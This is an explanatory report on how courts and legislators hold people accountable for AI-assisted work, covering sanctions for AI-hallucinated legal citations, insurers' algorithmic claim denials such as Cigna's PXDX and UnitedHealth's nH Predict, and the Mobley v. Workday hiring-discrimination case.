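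In the Ninth Circuit case *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a family seeking asylum filed a brief that cited two cases that did not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Mike Sethi, a California lawyer, signed the brief. Law graduates without a licence had written the legal argument, and no licensed lawyer at the firm had read the cited cases. The government's lawyers did not point out the fakes.

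A colleague, William Rounds, noticed the fake citations while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither case supported the points he had cited the fake ones for. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, but a few minutes later conceded it was "possible". The two lawyers eventually accepted that AI was the probable source, and said they had not suspected it because the firm banned AI.

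The judges held that Sethi broke the rules when he signed and filed the briefs, because his signature attested that he had reviewed the contents and that they were accurate. Using AI did not itself break any rule, they held. Because he had signed, Sethi could not excuse himself by showing that a subordinate had used AI without telling him. The judges punished both men mainly for making false statements to the court about the source of the errors. They fined each man $2,500, suspended both from the Ninth Circuit for six months and ordered them to send the decision to the clients, opponents and judge in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI for it.

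The family itself had won its appeal the previous November.

The Tenth Circuit gave a lighter penalty to a lawyer who admitted using AI. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer suing Frontier Airlines on her own behalf, had cited several non-existent cases. The judges fined her $1,000 and notified Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The difference between $1,000 and $2,500 is weak evidence that candour reduces the penalty, since different judges were dealing with different briefs. The judges in the other two cases gave stronger evidence when they wrote that candour would probably, or at least might, have led to a lesser penalty.

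This discount may still not persuade a lawyer to report a fake citation that no one else has noticed. Admitting the error is certain to be embarrassing and may bring a fine, while the other side may never notice it. In the asylum case, the government's lawyers did not. The Ninth Circuit tried to stop lawyers from quietly replacing fake citations by requiring them to tell the court and the opponent immediately what the error was and how it happened.

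Fines have stayed small since *Mata*, but some judges have turned to penalties that take work away from lawyers. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a fee dispute in Mississippi, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which both sides filed invented citations. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

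Courts can also hold lawyers responsible for documents that a colleague filed. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a California magistrate judge fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Penalizing poor supervision is a useful addition to the signature rule, because a firm could otherwise leave its most junior lawyer to sign whatever the software produced.

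### Do the sanctions deter anyone?

Charlotin's database held 1,455 decisions from around the world on 17 May 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a post for the Free Law Project, which publishes American court records, reports that it had more than 2,000 six months later. Charlotin was adding about three a day. Most of the 2,000 involve people representing themselves. The most recent separate figure for lawyers covers only the United States and dates from February 2026, when Elrod counted 239 cases in the database.

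Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 judgments from England and Wales, although some involved other problems with AI tools.

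Elrod concluded from the American figures that the problem is "getting worse—not better". She is probably right about absolute numbers, but the figures cannot show whether sanctions deter lawyers. Charlotin mostly records decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on invented material. If sanctions work, they should reduce only how often people leave invented material in their filings, but his total also depends on how many people draft with AI, how often someone notices the invented material, and how often a judge then writes about it.

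Meanwhile, AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students on summer placements used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opponents now know what to look for, and both Charlotin and the Free Law Project offer tools that check citations automatically. So the total could keep rising even if every lawyer had become more careful.

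It could also miss a growing share of the errors. Elrod observed that AI now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real cases, and the Ninth Circuit judges thought such errors might do more harm in the long run than invented cases. They are harder to catch because a quick search shows only whether a case exists, and someone must read it carefully to see whether it supports the argument. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to sample court filings, including those that drew no complaint, and track the proportion with false citations over several years.

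Sanctions are a poor deterrent for people without lawyers, who are behind most of the decisions. Someone fighting a single employment claim has no licence to lose and has probably never heard of *Mata*, whereas a lawyer files documents every week and reads about colleagues who were caught. Judges can still make people without lawyers pay. In August 2026, a California appeal court ordered a married couple who had cited non-existent authorities to cover their opponents' legal fees for the appeal, as the California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports. But others in the couple's position are unlikely to hear of such an order before they file.

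### Three kinds of rule

To prevent invented citations, courts have relied on the lawyer's signature on the filing, required lawyers to disclose their use of AI, or required signers to vouch specifically that the authorities they cite exist.

The Fifth Circuit drafted a rule that would have required more than a signature. Everyone who files a document would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. In many of the 13 public comments, people argued that existing duties were enough, and the judges dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on their website instead. A rule based on the signature needs no definition of AI and will not go out of date when the software changes, but every lawyer in the cases above was already under such a duty.

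Some American trial courts require lawyers to disclose that they used generative AI to prepare a brief. In the Northern District of Texas, the disclosure must appear on the first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also asks which tool they used and which passages it wrote. Disclosure helps the judge and the opponent decide what to check, and a lawyer who makes a false declaration cannot later excuse it as a typing error.

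The main weakness of disclosure is that signers can only disclose what they know. If Sethi's account is true, he would have declared in good faith that his firm had not used AI, and the fake cases would have been filed anyway. Some people may also use AI without deciding to. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, in which two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". As ordinary word processors and search engines add AI features, nearly every lawyer will have to make the declaration, and judges will learn little from it.

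Florida chose the third kind of rule. Several local courts had introduced their own disclosure requirements. *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) replaced them all from 15 June. Everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After a hearing, a judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require anyone to disclose AI use.

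In Florida, signers vouch for a document's general merits only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. On its face, a signer who searched diligently and was still misled would be in breach, although the judge need not impose a penalty. The scope of "accurately cited" is less clear. It includes a case's name and reference, but a court may have to decide whether a lawyer who gives these correctly but misdescribes the ruling has also broken the rule.

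Florida's rule is the best of the three designs for invented cases, because it concerns the fact that matters to the court and applies whether or not the signer knew about the AI. But its practical effect may be modest. Signers make the representation automatically by filing, so people without lawyers may make it without having read it. A sentence just above the signature line telling them to look up every case would probably do more to change their behavior.

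### The Civil Justice Council and witness statements

In its February 2026 proposals, the Civil Justice Council saw no need for a further rule about AI in legal argument if the document bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The council was also wary of making lawyers name the AI tools they used, because this might imply that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool.

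It proposed a different approach to evidence. For witness statements prepared for trial, the lawyer would have to declare that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" what the witness said. AI transcription would still be allowed. Expert witnesses could use AI if they explained how they used it and named the tools.

There is good reason to treat the two kinds of document differently. A judge can check a citation against published cases, so the judge has little need to know how the lawyer found it. But there is no such record of what a witness remembers, and if software has improved the wording of a statement, the judge may not be able to tell which parts are the witness's own.

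The council's proposals cover only civil courts, but a criminal case shows the danger. According to Bot Mutiny, a police officer in England gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and told it to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal judges said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

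The council's final report, published in October 2026, kept the same division. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court documents* reports 15 recommendations. None would impose a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or require them to name their tools. Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Under the interim version, the lawyer would have made that declaration. The change puts the duty on the person who knows what happened, but a witness may not know what the solicitor's software did to the draft.

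These are still recommendations, which the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to turn into a practice direction. The working group's remit did not cover people without lawyers, but it asked the council and the committee to consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency".

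## Health insurers that use AI to refuse treatment

A judge can look up the cases in a brief to test whether the lawyer who signed it checked them, but a patient whose health insurer won't pay for treatment has no similar way to find out whether the insurer's doctor opened the file before signing the refusal.

### Utilization review

American health insurers generally pay only for care they consider *medically necessary*. They decide this through *utilization review*, which can take place before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after treatment, once the bill has arrived. Typically a nurse screens the request, and a *medical director*, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides whether to refuse it.

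Software in this process can check whether a test fits the diagnosis, approve routine requests, predict how long a patient will need care, or choose which cases a doctor should look at. The insurer is the deployer and sometimes the developer too. The legal disputes are about refusals, and especially about how much a medical director must do before signing one.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, refused claims in bulk. Cigna's system, called PXDX, used a list of the diagnoses that justified each test or procedure. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for refusal, and a medical director signed off a whole batch without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds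 to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. PXDX was more than a decade old and far simpler than most of what people now call AI, but it raises the same question of whether a doctor's signature shows that the doctor reviewed the claim.

In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours, or one working week, at that average speed. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed more than 70 doctors working on it full-time for those two months.

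Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. According to former executives, an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so Cigna used to pay such bills without checking. PXDX made refusing almost free. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Properly reviewing those claims at even $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving.

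One of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

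Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had designed PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings. It rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them, but would not answer further questions. It pointed out that these reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. That is a fair point about PXDX, but the patients still had to pay.

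Many states already required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds, and a doctor had signed each of Cigna's refusals. A former executive told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought the system might be in a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's legal department approved it. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds could meet his state's requirement of a "thorough, fair and objective investigation".

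### What the doctor must do before refusing

California addressed this problem in 2024 with a law sponsored by the California Medical Association (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1120 (Becker)*, 2024). Under the law, an AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. In deciding, that person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

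Before the new law, California already allowed only competent licensed professionals to issue refusals. An insurer could argue that a doctor who clicked on a batch of claims satisfied that rule. The new law also requires considering each patient's circumstances, and an insurer could not easily argue that a doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds had done so. The law covers reviews after treatment too, so it still applies if an insurer waits for the bill before reviewing a claim, as Cigna did.

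The software itself must take into account the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the provider has described and other relevant information in the medical record. It may not rely solely on data about a group of patients, and insurers must periodically review its accuracy. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the statute "both prescriptive and vague", with some justification. The statute lists what the tool must base its "determination" on, but reserves determinations of medical necessity for licensed professionals. It also requires insurers to ensure that the tool does not "directly or indirectly" harm a patient, which would be a very broad duty if a regulator took it literally.

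The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law for health care service plans, and the Insurance Commissioner enforces it for other health insurers. Both can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure, and a health care service plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime. The statute does not itself give patients a right to sue. In May 2025, the California Department of Insurance explained the requirements to insurers in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025).

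A written refusal to a provider must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the treating doctor also knows whom to question. This is much more useful than the baker's "customer decisions contact" if the named person has read the file and can change the decision. But if the insurer expects its medical directors to clear tens of thousands of claims a month, the notice may put the medical director in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they had little control over.

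Later state laws use different wording. Texas's SB 815 (2025) forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". A doctor's signature would not make a refusal lawful if the software had chosen it, because the software would still have made part of the decision. But an insurer could argue that its software only made a recommendation and the doctor made the whole decision. A court would then have to decide how much influence counts as "partly", and that wording does not specify what the doctor should have read. Washington's SB 5395 avoids this difficulty by specifying what the reviewer must examine, so a reviewer who examined nothing would break the law.

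Of the four laws, Colorado's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* is the easiest to satisfy with a cursory review. An insurer may not refuse care "solely" on the output of an AI system without "human review and approval of the denial" by a competent licensed clinician or other regulated professional, along with a review of what the health plan covers. The law requires the professional to review the denial but does not say that they must open the patient's record. An insurer could therefore argue that a clinician who read a one-line summary and clicked "approve" had reviewed and approved the denial. A regulator could answer that approving a summary is not a review, and could cite the law's opening declaration, which calls for "meaningful human oversight". California's wording leaves much less room for this dispute.

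Colorado's law has stronger record-keeping requirements. The AI system must produce and keep audit logs and other documents that can show compliance. The insurer must also tell state agencies in writing where in the process it uses AI, what qualifications its reviewers have, and whether a human must approve a refusal. If the logs include when a clinician opened a record and for how long, an inspector could find another system like PXDX without waiting for a leak. If they contain only the system's outputs and the time of the clinician's click, they will be about as informative as the log of the baker's loan officer. The governor approved the law on 2 June 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not been enforced yet.

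A legislature that wanted to stop doctors from approving the software's decisions without reading the file could combine California's list of what the doctor must consider with Colorado's audit logs. A doctor who read the file could still miss the software's mistakes, and experiments would have to test whether doctors notice them.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Patients have also gone to court under much older law. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of the industry, describes what happened to Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

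Lokken belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. In November 2023, his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which had built a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients.

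According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program in place of physicians, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the program's results. They say the company knew the program was inaccurate because patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals against refusals. They also accuse the company of obstructing appeals by issuing a new refusal whenever a patient won, and by paying the few claims that got close to a final ruling.

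No court has yet decided whether any of this is true.

In the 2025 ruling, Judge John Tunheim wrote that UnitedHealth Group denied any use of nH Predict, which may have been his shorthand for a narrower denial. By February 2026, the company's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) described several uses. According to the company, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed staff work as care coordinators with patients and nursing facilities. They use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to check whether the patient still needs to be there. A coordinator can approve further care but not refuse it, and must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says that these physicians examine each case individually and do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care.

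If that is accurate, physicians made the decisions, though the program might still have influenced them. For example, if it predicted that a patient would be ready to leave on day 17, the coordinator might schedule a review for that day. The physician might never see the prediction, but it would have determined when someone first asked whether to stop paying. On this account, UnitedHealth would easily satisfy a ban on refusals based "solely" on AI. It would probably also satisfy Texas's "partly" standard, because choosing a review date is not the same as making the decision.

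**Why the contract claims survived.** Medicare patients must normally complete a four-level appeal before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because waiting could cause injuries that later payment would not repair, and because the company's alleged tactics would make it almost impossible to reach the final level. At this early stage, he had to assume that the allegations were true.

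The Medicare Act also overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims for this reason, including those for bad faith and for breaches of consumer and insurance statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California. To decide them, he would have had to rule on whether it was reasonable to refuse coverage or to use nH Predict, and federal rules already govern how these insurers make coverage decisions.

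The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies into a contract. Both depend on a sentence in the plan documents, where UnitedHealth told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. Tunheim reasoned that a court could compare what the company did with what it had promised without setting any standard for Medicare plans.

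Like Air Canada's webpage, the sentence shows how useful a company's own words can be to a claimant. But UnitedHealth could presumably write a weaker promise for future customers. The current promise is also open to interpretation. If it turns out that physicians signed refusals without examining them, the court will have to decide whether signing counts as "making" a decision. California's legislators tried to solve the same problem with the words "reviewing and considering".

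Tunheim's reasoning probably keeps SB 1120 and similar state laws from helping Medicare Advantage patients, since those laws also regulate how insurers decide on coverage. These patients have to rely on federal rules. According to Reed Smith, federal guidance from February 2024 lets Medicare Advantage insurers use AI to assist with coverage decisions as long as human professionals are involved in judging medical necessity. That requirement alone would be easy to meet by having someone approve the AI's decisions without properly reviewing them, but a federal regulation that Tunheim cites also requires insurers to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

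### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

Patients know almost nothing about how an insurer decided to refuse their treatment. In American civil cases, they can learn some of this through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026 but resisted many of the plaintiffs' requests. It argued that the case concerned only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians, and that much of the requested material was irrelevant to that question.

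On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs a good deal of what they wanted. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the company 21 days to produce, among other things:

- its policies and staff training for claims from skilled nursing facilities, going back to January 2017, before it used nH Predict;
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, along with the developers' names;
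- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this kind of care;
- projected savings on such care from the purchase of naviHealth;
- records from government investigations into its use of AI on these claims, and from its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict;
- the names and contact details of the medical directors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients.

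The company did not have to hand over nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, or figures for its overall profits. Lacking the code would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs if they had to prove that the predictions were wrong, but it matters less for their contract claims, which depend on who made the decisions. Evidence that managers disciplined coordinators for departing from the predicted length of stay would help them more than the code. Potter, citing the medical news site STAT, writes that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. If the personnel records show that the company enforced such a target, it will have more difficulty arguing that clinicians were free to disagree with the algorithm.

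Elkins also cited a 2024 report in which Senate committee staff said that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so the increase does not show which caused it. Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case.

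*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a new timetable for the case. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to represent everyone in a similar position. Both sides must finish gathering factual evidence by 11 March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

In August 2026, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) set out the theory that customers overpaid for their plans, because their premiums covered a review by clinicians that UnitedHealth did not provide. On this theory, patients would not each have to prove that they needed more treatment, since everyone in the group would have lost part of what they paid for. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices that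 a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth is raising this defence more than a year after the deadline.

Potter reports that Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, and that Cigna faces one over PXDX.

### How few patients appeal

Patients can appeal, as insurers often point out, and van Terheyden eventually got his $350. But Cigna itself estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that the amounts were small enough that many patients would grumble and pay.

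The often-quoted "90 per cent error rate" of nH Predict is the alleged share of appeals that patients won. According to Potter, the complaint in *Lokken* alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about two patients in every thousand appealed and nearly all of them won, which is very little evidence of how often the tool was wrong about the other 998. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they may win because they send in evidence that the insurer had not seen.

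Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market are less extreme. Potter cites data showing that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023, with or without AI. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so. Even if only one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 refusals denied care that the insurer should have covered, almost as many as were overturned on appeal. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the unchallenged refusals to estimate the true number.

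## Hiring software: the vendor, the employer and Colorado's 2026 law

A health insurer tells its customer when it refuses to pay, but someone who applies for a job online may get a two-line rejection or no reply, with no sign of whether a recruiter or a program rejected the application. Employers often buy the program from another company. In the leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicant sued the vendor, Workday, and none of the employers.

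### What Workday sells

Workday provides personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. An applicant who clicks on a job advertisement on LinkedIn, for example, may land on a Workday page within the employer's website, create an account and upload a CV. The features the employer has switched on determine what happens next. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to pick out the skills in the job posting and the CV, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In 2024, Workday bought HiredScore, which added two more features. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

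Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been turned down for all of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m.

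In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday under the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. His surviving federal claims are for *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. He has to identify the practice and prove that it caused such a disadvantage. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool harms a group is different from intending the harm, but she allowed him to ask to revive them if evidence of intent emerges.

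### Why a vendor can count as an employer

The three federal laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed with Workday on the first version of the complaint. After Mobley added detail, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on one of his theories in its July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

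Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. An agency "procures" workers for employers or jobs for workers, and she took procuring to mean finding. Mobley had found the vacancies himself and came across Workday only after deciding to apply, so Workday had just screened him. This reasoning fits Candidate Skills Match better than Fetch, which does look for candidates. But Fetch came into the case a year later, after Lin had dismissed the agency theory without giving Mobley permission to try again.

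Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' *agent*. All three laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeal courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a job. In one of the cases she relied on, an outside administrator had calculated pensions using mortality tables that resulted in larger payments for men than for women. The judges in that case considered what the employer had delegated, not how the administrator did the calculation. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently, since a vendor could otherwise escape liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

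Workday argued that the words "any agent" make only employers liable for what their agents do, not the agents themselves. It cited a 1993 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin's, that employees cannot sue individual supervisors under these laws. Lin replied that the 1993 judges had wanted to protect people of limited means and had thought it unnecessary to sue supervisors whom an employer already controls, and that neither reason applies to a large software company.

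Her best argument came from a hypothetical case she had put to Workday's lawyer at the hearing. In it, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what the tool was doing. If the vendor were also immune, nobody would be liable for a deliberate wrong. This responsibility gap is simpler than the one Matthias described, because somebody is plainly at fault and only the wording of the statute would prevent liability.

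Lin also limited when a software maker counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet is not its agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do play a part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and at this stage Lin had to assume that his allegations were true.

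### "Our customers maintain full control"

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. A spokesperson told HR Dive, a trade publication, in June 2026 that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes." The spokesperson also said that the software looks only at qualifications and that the company tests it rigorously.

The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is consistent with this. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that the program may have applied a "knockout" rule that the employer had written, such as a minimum qualification. A program that rejects everyone without a required licence can do so at any hour, and its maker would be in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet.

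*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, is the fullest academic defence of Lin's theory. It addresses a difficulty that Lin passed over quickly. In ordinary agency law, an agent works subject to the principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules or watch them operate. Workday might therefore be an independent contractor and fall outside the statutes. Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control the agent and need not exercise it. A lawyer is a client's agent even though the client does not tell the lawyer how to argue a motion. Chang argues that employers keep enough control over Workday because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a score or end the contract.

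On its own, that answer would also make a spreadsheet vendor an agent, since a customer can stop using a spreadsheet. Chang's argument depends mainly on a second test, which is how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its program rejects people before any recruiter sees them, but not if it only supplies a searchable list of candidates. Recommendations are harder to classify. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow them, whatever the recruiters' formal powers, but not if recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. An applicant could support a claim that the vendor is an agent by citing its advertising, such as a promise to cut recruiters' screening time by some percentage.

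This is a sensible test of who made a decision, and a similar one would expose the loan officer who approved the baker's refusal. Its drawback for Mobley is that the answer may differ between employers, or between two recruiters in the same office. Workday has since made that argument against him.

Chang also responds to a political change. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley in a brief in April 2024. In January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, and that April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Supreme Court had also ruled, in *Loper Bright* (2024), that judges may no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. Chang argues that the agent theory survives these changes because it depends on the word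 "agent" in the statutes and its ordinary legal meaning. Lin's order supports this, since she reasoned from the statutes' wording and earlier court decisions.

Chang's argument is less convincing where it treats California's October 2025 employment regulations as independent support. The regulations define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional function, even through an automated system. But the regulators finished them after Lin's ruling, and Chang notes that their wording closely follows hers.

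Vendors are likely to object that liability on this scale would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. A vendor as big as Workday can negotiate that division, but a small one might have to accept whatever indemnity a large employer demanded.

### From one applicant to 15,000

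One man's rejections can't show much about a program that employers across the country use, so Mobley asked to bring his age claim together with other applicants. In May 2025, Lin agreed to a *collective action*, which people must opt into, unlike a class action, which normally includes everyone who fits the description. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The quoted phrase means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that result either went to the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

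Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin quoted the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and thought that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as a refusal to recommend. Workday also objected that some applicants were unqualified for some of the jobs. Lin replied that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications might still matter later, she said, to claims for damages.

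Preliminary certification only allowed the lawyers to notify people who might join the case. Workday warned that the notice might invite claims from hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. That figure, sometimes quoted as the size of the case, counts all rejected applications, whatever the applicant's age and whether or not the employer had turned on any AI. In the end, just over 15,000 people joined.

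Two months later Lin added the HiredScore features, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and in December 2025 she approved a plan for the notices. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 she said the evidence indicated the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". She has also rejected Workday's argument that the age law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. In July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit immediately.

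**The California claims.** On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed the applicants, including those who live in other states, to also proceed under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. She found a sufficient connection to California in their allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. More important for vendors, she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, quote her conclusion that an agent is "directly liable" under California law for its own part in regulated activities. To win, the applicants will not have to prove first that each of hundreds of employers broke the law. Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

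Workday has tested its software for bias, but the applicants are not allowed to see the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, whose firm advises employers, report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held the data to be covered by lawyer-client privilege. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to any regulator. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The article recommends that other companies also have their lawyers direct their bias tests. A company that does so can tell customers it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say they suffered it.

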